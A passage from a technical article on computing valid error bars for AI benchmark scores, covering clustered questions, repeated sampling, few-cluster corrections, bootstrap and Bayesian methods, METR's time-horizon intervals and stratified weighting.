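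It is less clear why questions on a DROP passage should be so much more alike. Perhaps many of them depend on the same few facts, so a model that misreads the passage gets several wrong. The correlation also depends on the model, so evaluators should recompute these ratios for newer models. It depends on the score being analysed too. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), for example, defines the correlation for the differences between paired results instead of the results themselves.

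Benchmarks with automatically generated questions can have far larger design effects. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) turned 118 rules for maintaining industrial equipment into 6,690 multiple-choice questions, about 57 per rule. They estimated the effective sample size at about 130. For clusters of equal size, that implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.9, so a model that answers one question about a rule correctly will usually answer the others correctly too. Treating the 6,690 questions as independent would make the error bars about seven times too narrow. The three best models scored within one point of each other, and rule-level tests could not separate them.

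### Repeated answers to one question

Evaluators often ask a model each question several times because its answers vary. The answers to one question form a cluster, since a hard question is hard every time. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, attributes Miller's factor of three to repeated sampling of the same item. In Miller's paper, the factor comes from different questions about the same passage, but repeated answers can distort the error bar as much.

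As with repeated attempts on AISI's network, repeats reduce only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. If x is the model's long-run success rate on a question, and the model answers each of N questions K times:

variance of the average = [variance of x + (average variance of an answer)/K]/N

In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. The variance of a single answer, x(1 − x), averages 1/6 over all x. These add up to 1/4 with one answer per question. Averaging K answers per question divides the second part by K, so the total becomes 1/12 + 1/(6K), which equals 1/4 multiplied by (1 + 2/K)/3.

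Two answers per question therefore cut the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the 1/12 from the choice of questions remains. Kish's formula gives the same result. The intraclass correlation is (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3, and dividing the design effect, 1 + (K − 1)/3, by K gives (1 + 2/K)/3, which is the variance as a fraction of its value with one answer per question.

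Pooling all NK answers as if they were separate questions divides the full 1/4 by NK. With 100 questions, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Answers per question | From question averages | From pooled answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

The pooled standard error falls towards zero as the number of answers per question grows, even though the test still has only 100 questions. Averaging the answers to each question before computing the standard error avoids this problem. The 100 averages are independent draws, and their spread includes the differences between questions and any randomness in the answers that remains after averaging.

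Running the whole test several times and reporting the standard deviation of the run scores has the opposite problem, because it omits the variation from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that every run uses the same questions, so the spread between runs reflects only the randomness in the model's answers. If the model always gave the same answer to each question, the spread would be zero, although a different set of questions would still change the score. In the example with 100 questions, ten runs would give a standard error of 1.3 points for their average, while the right figure for new questions is 3.2.

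How much repeats help depends on the task. NIST compared word problems about small tables with questions about whether logical arguments are valid. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each task. When given the same question repeatedly, the models were more consistent on the table task, but their success varied more from one table question to another. Repeats would therefore narrow the error bar more on the logic task than on the table task, where new questions would help more.

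Repeated ratings by AI judges can be almost redundant. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models judge whether answers agreed with a reference, ten times per item. On a sample in which about half the answers were correct, the intraclass correlations (ρ) were between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings of an item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Because the effective number of ratings cannot exceed 1/ρ, even unlimited ratings of an item would carry no more information than two independent ones.

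The error also affected estimates built on the ratings. Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard model that assumes an item's ratings are independent once its true label is fixed. They used it to estimate how often the judges accept wrong answers, in 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. None of the model's 95% intervals contained the rate computed from human labels. When they added a parameter for the correlation, coverage on the half-correct sample rose to 90%, still short of 95%.

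Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, as a substitute for averaging over repeats. In a true-or-false version of his example, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so every success rate becomes 0 or 1. This removes the answer randomness but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which repeats cannot reduce. It can also change the score. If success rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, Miller recommends reading the probability the model assigns to the correct option, which removes the answer randomness without changing the model's behaviour.

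A report on repeated answers should also let readers tell a rate per question from a rate per answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which four of 328 test prompts led to a response that the scoring method rated as more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of the four, about half of the sampled responses showed the problem. The card does not give the total number of harmful responses, so readers can calculate the share of prompts with a problem (1.2%) but not the share of responses, which is what matters to someone using the model.

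### Unequal, crossed and nested groups

When clusters differ in size, Anglin follows Kish in using the average size for B, which is a reasonable approximation if the sizes are similar. The exact formula replaces B with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n, because the number of pairs in a cluster grows with the square of its size. If half of the 20 invented families had 15 trials and the other half had five, the average would still be ten, but the exact formula would use 12.5, and the design effect would be 4.45 instead of 3.7.

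The approximation is badly wrong when one cluster is much larger than the rest. Suppose one family had 105 trials and the other 19 had five each. The average size is still ten, but the design effect is 18, so the 200 trials give only as much precision as 11 independent ones. Averaging the 20 family rates with equal weight would raise the effective sample size to 46, but it would also change what the score estimates if the large family is unusually hard or easy. Miller's formula accounts for unequal sizes automatically, but it cannot restore the precision lost to them.

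Other tests have crossed groupings, in which each trial belongs to two clusters at once. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how language models imitate ideologies, models answered up to 116 survey questions for each of 2,700 biographical profiles. Two answers can share a question or a profile, so clustering by only one of these leaves some related answers in different clusters. The study uses two-way clustered standard errors. This method sums the products of residuals over all pairs of answers that share a question or a profile, counting each pair once. The large effect of ideology survived the correction, but several small effects of race and age did not.

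Tests that ask every question in several wordings are crossed as well. With Q questions, W wordings and K answers to each combination, the variance of the average is:

V(question)/Q + V(wording)/W + V(question and wording together)/(QW) + V(answer)/(QWK)

The third term covers questions that are unusually easy or hard in one particular wording. If the choice of wording shifts the whole score with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a test with two wordings has a standard error of at least 3/√2, or about 2.1 points, however many questions it contains. Clustering by question leaves out this error, as it leaves out the error from the choice of languages in MGSM when those languages count as a sample.

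*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates these sampled sources of variation from fixed choices such as the temperature or the scoring method. Adding questions, wordings or answers reduces the variation from the sampled sources but not from the fixed choices, so evaluators have to repeat the test under other choices and either average the results or report how much the score changes.

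The correction also fails when evaluators group trials at the wrong level. If they clustered the invented test by job, every cluster would contain a single trial, the design effect would be 1, and the interval would be the naive one. Clustering by family covers any correlation between jobs inside a family, because the sum in Miller's formula includes every pair of trials in the family. Evaluators should therefore cluster by the highest independent unit, even if the log contains several levels below it.

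Clustering at too high a level can make the interval far too wide when the test includes every group at that level, as in Abadie and colleagues' simulation. When the groups are a sample, there may be too few of them for a reliable standard error. De Silva and colleagues' 118 rules cover 16 types of equipment. Their effective sample of 130 is appropriate for a claim about other rules for the same equipment, but a claim about new types would rest on only 16 clusters, one of which, air handling units, accounts for 58% of the questions.

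## Getting a valid interval from only a few groups

The interval from 69.3% to 90.7% for the invented test is still slightly too narrow. Its standard error of 5.4 percentage points is only a rough estimate, because it is based on how much success rates differ across 20 task families. Multiplying it by 1.96 doesn't account for that imprecision.

### Why few clusters make the interval too narrow

If the families' success rates are normally distributed, an estimate of their variance from m families has a standard deviation of √(2/(m − 1)) times the true variance. That is 32% of the true variance with 20 families and 71% with five.

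The estimated standard error can be too small or too large, and the effects on coverage don't cancel. A nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 67% of the time if the estimated standard error is half the true one, and 99.7% of the time if it is one and a half times the true one. Coverage averages 83% across these two cases, even though the estimated standard errors average to the true one.

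Miller's clustered standard error also has a small downward bias. It uses each score's distance from the average of the same trials, and scores lie closer to their own average than to the true one. With m clusters of equal size, the squared standard error is on average (m − 1)/m of its correct value, so evaluators can multiply the square by m/(m − 1) to correct it. In the reading test with three passages, this raises the standard error from 23.6 to 28.9 points. The invented test doesn't need the correction if the evaluators divide by 19, as most software does, when they compute the standard deviation of the 20 family rates.

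Even without the bias, a multiplier of 1.96 is too small. The table gives the coverage of an interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, and the multiplier needed for 95% coverage. Both assume clusters of equal size whose averages are normally distributed.

| Clusters | Coverage with 1.96 | Multiplier for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.1% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 87.8% | 2.78 |
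| 10 | 91.8% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 93.5% | 2.09 |
| 30 | 94.0% | 2.05 |
| 50 | 94.4% | 2.01 |

Researchers often treat about 50 clusters as the minimum for ordinary clustered standard errors. In a 2015 guide, the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller write that "few" can mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50 equal-sized clusters, depending on the data, and that the threshold is higher when cluster sizes differ.

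The table shows no threshold at 50 clusters, and 50 can still be too few. The standard error depends heavily on one cluster if that cluster holds half of the trials, and almost entirely on three clusters if the other 47 have perfect scores. Bowyer and colleagues avoid naming a sample size above which the central limit theorem is safe, because that size depends so much on the context.

### Using the t distribution

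The multipliers in the last column come from Student's t distribution. If we draw values from a normal distribution and divide the error in their average by its estimated standard error, the result follows a t distribution. It has heavier tails than the normal distribution because the estimated standard error is sometimes much too small. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, which equal the number of clusters minus one for a plain average.

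The invented test has 20 families and therefore 19 degrees of freedom, so the evaluators replace 1.96 with 2.093. The margin becomes 2.093 × 5.44, or 11.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from 68.6% to 91.4%. In surveys with strata, the degrees of freedom equal the number of clusters minus the number of strata, so treating the routine and hard conditions as strata would leave 18 and raise the multiplier only slightly, to 2.101.

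With three clusters, the correction is large. Multiplying the reading test's standard error of 28.9 points by 4.30 gives a margin of 124 points on either side of the 50% score. Three passages that differ this much provide almost no information about other passages.

The t distribution corrects only the multiplier on the standard error. Like the Wald interval, the t interval is symmetric around the observed score, so it can extend past 100%. It also assumes that the estimated spread is independent of the average, and Bowyer and colleagues point out that this is false for pass-or-fail scores, whose variance shrinks as the average nears 0 or 1. When they used t intervals for the difference between two models' scores on independent questions, coverage improved, but with very few questions the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide.

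### Adjusting the effective sample size

Evaluators can avoid impossible values by putting the same correction into a Wilson interval. The previous section replaced the number of trials with the effective sample size, about 54 for the invented test. Anglin makes a further reduction, using a method from survey statistics:

adjusted size = effective sample size × (1.96/t)²

Here t is the multiplier for the available degrees of freedom. An interval's width is roughly proportional to 1.96 divided by the square root of the sample size, so shrinking the sample size by this factor has the same effect as replacing 1.96 with t.

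For the invented test, multiplying 54.1 by (1.96/2.093)², or 0.877, gives an adjusted size of 47.4. The Wilson interval for a success rate of 80% in 47.4 trials is 66.6% to 88.9%.

The Agresti-Coull interval adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the adjusted sample and then uses the Wald formula. It runs from 66.3% to 89.1%. Both intervals are lower than the t interval because they pull the estimate towards 50%.

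The difference matters more when the score is close to 100%. The agent succeeded in 95 of 100 routine trials, spread over ten families. If the intraclass correlation were 0.1, the t interval would run from 88.2% to 101.8%, and the adjusted Wilson interval from 83.4% to 98.6%.

Having few clusters therefore reduces precision in two ways, through the design effect and through the degrees of freedom. Anglin gives an example with 400 texts, a score of 90% and an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The margin of the adjusted interval is 4.3 points with 40 writers and ten texts each, but 9.3 points with eight writers and 50 texts each. Most of the increase comes from the design effect, but the loss of degrees of freedom alone makes the interval about a sixth wider.

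This method is weak because evaluators have to estimate the intraclass correlation from the same few clusters. The estimate can be zero or negative by chance, which removes the correction for clustering. If every trial succeeded, the scores don't vary, so the correlation can't be estimated. A cautious evaluator could then assume a correlation of 1 and count each cluster as a single observation. Ten families with perfect scores would count as ten successes out of ten, however many trials each had.

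### Resampling whole clusters

The first two corrections need a formula for the standard error, and many scores, such as F1, don't have a convenient one. F1 is a common score for classifiers that combines the share of relevant items a classifier finds with the share of its selections that are relevant. Evaluators often use a bootstrap for such scores. They repeatedly sample from the observed data with replacement, recompute the score each time, and measure how much it varies.

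An ordinary bootstrap draws single trials and so ignores clustering. The cluster bootstrap works like this on the invented test:

1. Draw 20 families at random from the 20 in the test, with replacement, so that some families appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten trials of every family drawn, and compute the score.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and put the scores in order.
4. Take the 25th and 975th scores as the limits of the 95% interval.

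The hierarchical bootstrap adds a step after the first. For each family drawn, it also draws ten trials with replacement from that family's ten.

The extra step of resampling the trials inside each family counts some of the uncertainty twice. In the invented test, the families' observed success rates have a variance of 0.0592, of which 0.0112 comes from chance within families. Resampling whole families already reproduces the full variance, so resampling the trials as well adds the chance part again.

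The correct standard error is 5.44 points. The cluster bootstrap would give about 5.30, because it has the same (m − 1)/m bias as Miller's formula, and the hierarchical bootstrap would give about 5.76. With 1.96 standard errors on either side, the interval would be roughly 69.6% to 90.4% for the cluster bootstrap and 68.7% to 91.3% for the hierarchical bootstrap. The hierarchical interval almost matches the t interval only because its double counting happens to add about as much width as the missing t multiplier would.

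The hierarchical bootstrap counts the noise within clusters twice, which widens the interval. This extra width depends heavily on the number of trials per cluster. When each cluster has only a few trials, the noise within clusters is large and the interval is too wide. The width that the t distribution adds depends only on the number of clusters.

Both kinds of bootstrap become unreliable when nearly all trials succeed. If the data contain no failures, neither does any resample, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Anglin found that even with independent trials and a true success rate of 95%, the percentile bootstrap (the method in the steps above, applied to single trials) had only 66% coverage with 20 trials and 38% with ten.

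Anglin proposes adding imaginary data, called pseudo-counts, before resampling. For independent trials, this means one success and one failure. For clustered data, it means one participant with one success and one failure. For F1, the imaginary participant has one true positive, one false positive, one true negative and one false negative. Some resamples then include the imaginary participant, sometimes more than once, so the interval no longer collapses. Adding more imaginary data can make the interval less reliable. With two successes and two failures, coverage for independent trials fell as low as 25% in some small samples with high true rates, because the resampled scores moved too far towards 50%.

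It is less settled whether to bootstrap small evaluations at all. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against bootstrap intervals at that size. The accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Clusters take the place of items in a cluster bootstrap, so the invented test, with 20 families, is only just above that minimum.

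### A Bayesian model with a success rate for each cluster

The last remedy models the clusters directly. Bowyer and colleagues use a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own success rate and these rates vary around an overall rate θ, the quantity the evaluators want to know. It has four parts:

- θ could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally plausible before the test.
- A number d, which controls how alike the clusters are, has a Gamma(1, 1) distribution. This is an exponential distribution with an average of 1.
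- Each cluster's success rate is a draw from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, which has an average of θ.
- Each trial succeeds with its cluster's success rate.

The variance of the cluster rates is θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1), and the variance of a single pass-or-fail score is θ(1 − θ). The intraclass correlation is the ratio of the two, 1/(d + 1). A large d means that the clusters have nearly the same success rate. A d close to 0 means that the agent nearly always succeeds in some clusters and nearly always fails in the others.

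The evaluators don't need to estimate each cluster's rate. Averaging over all the rates it could have gives the probability of Y successes in N trials:

P(Y) = C(N, Y) × B(Y + dθ, N − Y + d(1 − θ)) / B(dθ, d(1 − θ))

C(N, Y) is the number of ways to choose which Y trials succeed, and B is the beta function. Clusters are independent once θ and d are fixed, so the likelihood of the whole test is the product of these probabilities over all clusters.

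Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their starting distributions and weight each pair by its likelihood. They then resample the θ values with replacement, in proportion to the weights. The middle 95% of the resampled values is the credible interval.

In the reading test, the model answered four, two and zero of the four questions correctly on the three passages. For θ = 0.5 and d = 1, the probabilities of these results are 0.273, 0.141 and 0.273, and their product is 0.0105. For θ = 0.5 and d = 10, the probabilities are 0.098, 0.315 and 0.098, and their product is 0.0030. The pair with d = 1 gets 3.5 times the weight of the pair with d = 10, because the scores on the passages differ more than one would expect under weak correlation. The pair with d = 10 still counts, so the interval averages over strong and weak correlations instead of relying on one estimate of the correlation.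 This is the method's main advantage when there are few clusters.

The prior for d needs more scrutiny than the prior for θ. An exponential distribution with a mean of 1 gives a 90% prior probability that the intraclass correlation is above 0.3, and only about a 1 in 8,000 probability that it is below 0.1. Yet RACE-H had a correlation of roughly 0.09 in Miller's data. With many clusters, the data will outweigh the prior, but with few clusters and a weak true correlation, the interval will probably be too wide. For a more neutral prior, evaluators could draw the correlation ρ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set d = (1 − ρ)/ρ.

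This is a simple hierarchical Bayesian model, and evaluators can add levels to it. Bowyer and colleagues suggest doing so for pass@K, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in K attempts. The Bayesian model would include a success rate for each question and an overall distribution of those rates. They write that they don't know how best to construct an interval for pass@K with the central limit theorem or other non-Bayesian methods.

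### Two simulations with different winners

Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals on data simulated from the beta-binomial model. The set-up otherwise matched their simulation of independent questions, with 3 to 100 questions in each set of results. They compared the central limit theorem, the bootstrap and Bayesian methods, with and without accounting for clusters, as well as Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals that ignored the clusters. The Bayesian clustered model was the only method with the right coverage at every size; the methods that failed included clustered standard errors with the usual multiplier of 1.96. Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for this kind of data.

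Anglin tested one. The simulated population had 2,000 participants with 60 texts each, and a classifier labelled each text correctly or incorrectly. Its success rate varied between participants, with an average of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 points, so the intraclass correlation was about 0.1. Anglin drew samples of 5 to 50 participants, with an average of either three or 30 texts each, and repeated this 1,000 times for each number of participants. These are the results for 20 participants with about 30 texts each:

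| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Agresti-Coull, effective sample size | 93.0% |
| Agresti-Coull, effective sample size and degrees of freedom | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 94.7% |

With 1,000 samples, a method whose true coverage was 95% would typically show coverage within about 0.7 percentage points of that. The two results of 94.7% are consistent with 95%, but the other two methods fall short by more than chance can easily explain. All four did much better than an Agresti-Coull interval that ignored the clusters, whose coverage was about 65% across samples of 5 to 50 participants. Wald intervals had too little coverage even after adjustment, as expected for a score of 90%.

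The hierarchical bootstrap worked well at 30 texts per participant, which fits the double counting described above. With Anglin's settings and 20 participants, the extra resampling makes the standard error about 7% too large, which roughly supplies the 7% wider interval that the t distribution calls for. With only three texts per participant, the standard error would be about 20% too large, and Anglin found the hierarchical bootstrap overly conservative at that size. The cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts had coverage close to 95% and narrower intervals there, so Anglin recommends it for clusters of about three.

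This calculation also suggests that the hierarchical bootstrap should fail with very few large clusters. With five participants and 30 texts each, the double counting and the (m − 1)/m bias almost cancel, so the standard error is about right, but an interval based on the t distribution would be 42% wider. In Anglin's simulation, coverage stayed approximately right even at these sizes, presumably because an imaginary participant with a 50% score has a large effect when there are only five real ones. Evaluators can't rely on this when the true score is near 50%, because the imaginary participant would then add little spread.

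The two simulations do not contradict each other. Bowyer and colleagues did not test Anglin's best method, Wilson or Agresti-Coull intervals with an adjusted sample size, and Anglin did not test theirs, a Bayesian model. They also simulated very different tests. Correlations averaged about 0.6 in Bowyer and colleagues' data and 0.1 in Anglin's. Bowyer and colleagues used true scores ranging from 0 to 1, while Anglin's population averaged 90%.

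Bowyer and colleagues drew their simulated data from the same distributions that the Bayesian model used as priors, which gave it an advantage. When they instead drew θ from other distributions or fixed it at 50%, 80% or 95%, the clustered model stayed close to the right coverage. But the checks they describe change only θ, and the prior for d is more questionable. They also don't report the number of clusters, so we can't tell from their results how many the method needs. Anglin simulated clustered samples with only one score and one correlation. The adjusted intervals are therefore better supported when scores are high and correlation is weak, and the Bayesian model is better supported when correlation is strong.

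Anglin also drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole population instead of sampling participants first. Intervals that ignored clustering then had about 95% coverage, even though texts by the same participant were still similar. This agrees with Abadie and colleagues' argument that whether evaluators should cluster their standard errors depends on how they sample.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses a hierarchical bootstrap to compute error bars for one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to task length. The time horizon is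 the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

There is no simple formula for the standard error of that crossing point. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and got its intervals by resampling at three levels:

1. Draw task families with replacement.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each task drawn, draw the model's attempts with replacement.
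4. Fit the curve again and record where it crosses 50%.

After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the crossing points is the interval.

Repeated attempts at a task add little information, because a model tends to get the same result each time. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 26 models, 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures. That figure would have been about 60% if success depended only on the model and the length of the task, and attempts were otherwise independent. Nguyen and Fithian use a beta-binomial model for these attempts so that a task with many runs does not count for too much.

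METR's current suite has 228 tasks in 79 families, above the usual threshold of 50 clusters. But the strongest models succeed at nearly all the short tasks, so their crossing point depends on the few tasks long enough for them to fail. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is more than four times the estimate. METR notes that its limits had historically been about a factor of two from the estimate in each direction, and that they widen as models approach the top of the suite.

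At that time, the suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Suppose the long tasks that decide a model's time horizon came from five of 79 families. A resample would draw these families five times in total on average, but the total would commonly range from one to ten. When a resample includes few of the long tasks the model fails, the success curve stays high and crosses 50% at a much longer task length.

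More attempts at the same tasks would not solve this problem, but new long tasks do help. When METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the intervals for recent models became much narrower. Models soon outgrew the new suite as well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

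METR's method may also make the intervals somewhat too wide. METR's task families contain about three tasks on average, and Anglin found the hierarchical bootstrap too conservative with clusters of that size. It is unclear how much this matters here, since a time horizon is not a simple average and METR gives tasks in large families less weight.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, avoids the double counting by drawing only whole families. It uses 1,000 resamples for each interval and marks the interval as unusable if curve-fitting fails in more than 5% of them. This check is sensible because a resample with few informative tasks may not determine a curve. Each model has results from 63 to 79 families in the newer suite, but the number falls to five in an older dataset. Five families allow only 126 different resamples, however many are drawn.

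No form of resampling would reveal that METR's curve has the wrong shape. METR assumes that tasks become steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. When they fitted a more flexible curve, the time horizons of some models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Those intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the shape of the curve.

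### Choosing a method

For simple success rates, the choice of interval method depends mainly on the number of clusters and how close the rate is to 0 or 1. Cluster size matters most for the bootstrap.

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| At least 50 clusters of similar size, score between about 10% and 90% | Clustered standard error; 1.96 and t give nearly the same interval |
| 10 to 49 clusters, score between about 10% and 90% | Clustered standard error with t |
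| At least 10 clusters, score near 0 or 1 | Wilson or Agresti-Coull with the sample size adjusted for clustering and degrees of freedom |
| Fewer than 10 clusters | Beta-binomial model, repeated with a different prior for d |
| No simple formula, about three trials per cluster | Cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts |
| No simple formula, about 30 trials per cluster | Hierarchical bootstrap with pseudo-counts |
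| Every trial succeeded, or every trial failed | Wilson or Clopper-Pearson, counting each cluster as one observation |

The cut-offs are rough, since they come from a few simulations and the t distribution. If the clusters are very unequal, evaluators should use a method meant for fewer clusters. With fewer than ten clusters, they should also publish each cluster's result, because any interval will depend heavily on assumptions they cannot test with so few clusters.

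The invented test has 20 families and a score of 80%, so the t interval of 68.6% to 91.4% is reasonable. It is about twice as wide as the naive interval, but it does not yet account for the two conditions.

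## Estimating a score from separate conditions and weighting it to real use

The 80% score weights routine and hard jobs equally. If nine in ten real jobs are routine, it underestimates performance on real jobs, and widening the error bar to account for clusters does not correct this.

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) distinguishes the target mix, which defines what the score estimates, from the sampling mix, which determines where evaluators collect data. Evaluators can take the target mix from usage logs or choose one deliberately, and it doesn't have to match the mix of trials in the test.

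### The stratified estimator

Let W be a stratum's share of the target population, with the shares adding up to 1. The evaluators run n trials in the stratum and find an average score ȳ and a variance s². The stratified estimator adds up the weighted averages:

score = Σ W × ȳ

variance of the score = Σ W² × s²/n

Both sums run over all strata. Multiplying an average by W multiplies its variance by W², and the variances add because the trials in different strata are independent.

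In the invented test, the weighted score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 65%, or 92%. If trials are independent within each condition, the variance is:

0.9² × (0.95 × 0.05/100) + 0.1² × (0.65 × 0.35/100) ≈ 0.00041

The standard error is 2.0 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 88% to 96%. This interval does not overlap the naive interval of 74.5% to 85.5%, even though both come from the same 200 results.

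The formula allows trials in different strata to have different distributions. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, use it to combine human and automatic ratings, and assume only that examples are i.i.d. within each stratum and independent across strata. In the simulations in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026), 95% intervals from stratified samples contained the true value 95.4% of the time on average, and between 94.2% and 96.3% of the time in every set-up.

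### Why differences between strata drop out of the error

The law of total variance splits the variance of a score into two parts. If μ is the true average in a stratum and σ² the true variance inside it, then for a job drawn at random from the whole population:

variance of one score = Σ W × σ² + Σ W × (μ − overall average)²

The p(1 − p) in the naive formula is the sum of the average variance within conditions and the variance between them. For an equal mix of routine and hard jobs, the variances within the two conditions are 0.0475 and 0.2275, which average 0.1375. Each condition's success rate is 15 percentage points from the overall 80%, so the variance between conditions is 0.15², or 0.0225. The total is 0.16.

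When each condition has a fixed quota of trials, every rerun has the same mix, so only the variation within each condition contributes to the error. The stratified variance formula therefore doesn't include the difference between the two conditions' true rates.

Suppose the target population is half routine and half hard, so the evaluators sampled in proportion to the weights. The naive interval is then centered correctly but 8% too wide, because it uses a variance of 0.16/200 instead of 0.1375/200. The excess would be larger if the success rates differed more between conditions. With rates of 100% and 0%, the correct standard error would be zero, while the naive one would be 3.5 points.

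### Oversampling hard jobs

The naive interval for the invented test is centered on 80%, but the true rate is 92% if real use is 90% routine and the observed rates are exact. Collecting more data would make the evaluators more confident in the wrong number, because the interval would narrow around 80%. With half the trials hard, the interval would contain 92% about 43% of the time with 50 trials and less than 1% of the time with 200. With 2,000 trials, it would run from about 78% to 82%.

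Evaluators can also weight the score correctly and still get the error bar wrong. Routine jobs make up 0.9 of real use and 0.5 of the test, so each routine trial should count 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and each hard trial 0.2 times. Averaging the 200 weighted scores gives the correct score, 92%. But if evaluators then divide the standard deviation of the weighted scores by √200, they get a standard error of 5.9 points, almost three times the correct 2.0. This happens because a success counts as 1.8 in one condition and 0.2 in the other, and the calculation treats that difference as chance variation. Hait derives the same large variance for tests that draw each trial's condition at random, but that variance does not apply when each condition has a fixed quota of trials.

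### Which strata narrow the interval

Strata narrow the interval only if success rates differ between them. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using model responses that people had already rated. They had an automatic judge score every response, grouped responses with similar scores into ten strata, and estimated the average human rating from a quarter of the human labels, with and without the strata. In eight tests on preference data, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher without the strata. For one question-answering system, it was almost three times as high. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the automatic scores, which made the strata random.

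The automatic scores do not have to be accurate for the estimate to be valid. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups a model's answers by the model's stated confidence, and people then check a random sample from each group. An overconfident model does not bias the result, because the estimate depends only on random sampling within each group and on the groups' known sizes. Badly chosen groups make the estimate less precise, but the interval is usually at worst about as wide as one from simple random sampling.

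It can be worse if evaluators take very few trials from each stratum. In computer engineering, for example, simulating a new processor is so slow that engineers simulate only short stretches of each program and estimate the program's average speed from those. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (Ekman, 2026) compared ways of choosing 20 stretches from each of ten standard programs. One method sorted the stretches into 20 strata by which pieces of code they ran. Another sorted them by 38 performance measurements from a baseline processor, such as how often it waited for memory. Both methods took one stretch at random from each stratum, and Ekman calculated the margins of error for a processor much faster than the baseline.

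| Method | 95% margin of error with 20 stretches |
|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | Over 30% for two programs, about 20% for three others |
| Strata based on code | Wider than random sampling for about half the programs, once over 70% |
| Strata based on performance | Under 10% for most programs, about 20% for the worst |

The same code can run at very different speeds depending on its data, so the strata based on code still had a lot of variation inside them. That alone would not make the margins wider than those from random sampling. The variance formula suggests that taking only one stretch from a large stratum could explain the rest. If a stratum covers 40% of a program and varies as much as the whole program does, a single stretch from it contributes 0.4² = 0.16 times the program's variance to the error variance. For a random sample of 20 stretches, the total is only 1/20 = 0.05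 times the program's variance.

The results for larger samples fit this explanation. With several stretches per stratum, Ekman needed 1,917 stretches across the ten programs when the strata were based on performance and 6,818 when they were based on code, compared with 24,079 for random sampling. But Ekman allowed the stratified margins to be 50% wider. A random sample with equally wide margins would need about 10,700 stretches, which is 5.6 times as many as the performance strata needed but only 1.6 times as many as the code strata needed. The performance strata also require a large random sample on the baseline processor first, which is worthwhile only if engineers reuse the strata many times.

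An AI evaluator who sorts a benchmark into 20 topics and runs one question from each would face the same risk if one topic made up a large part of the target population. The next section covers how many trials each stratum should get.

### Strata that contain clusters

The interval from 88% to 96% assumes independent trials, but each condition has ten families of ten trials. Evaluators can correct for both at once by computing a clustered variance in each stratum and then applying the weights:

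variance of the score = Σ W² × (s²/n) × [1 + ρ(B − 1)]

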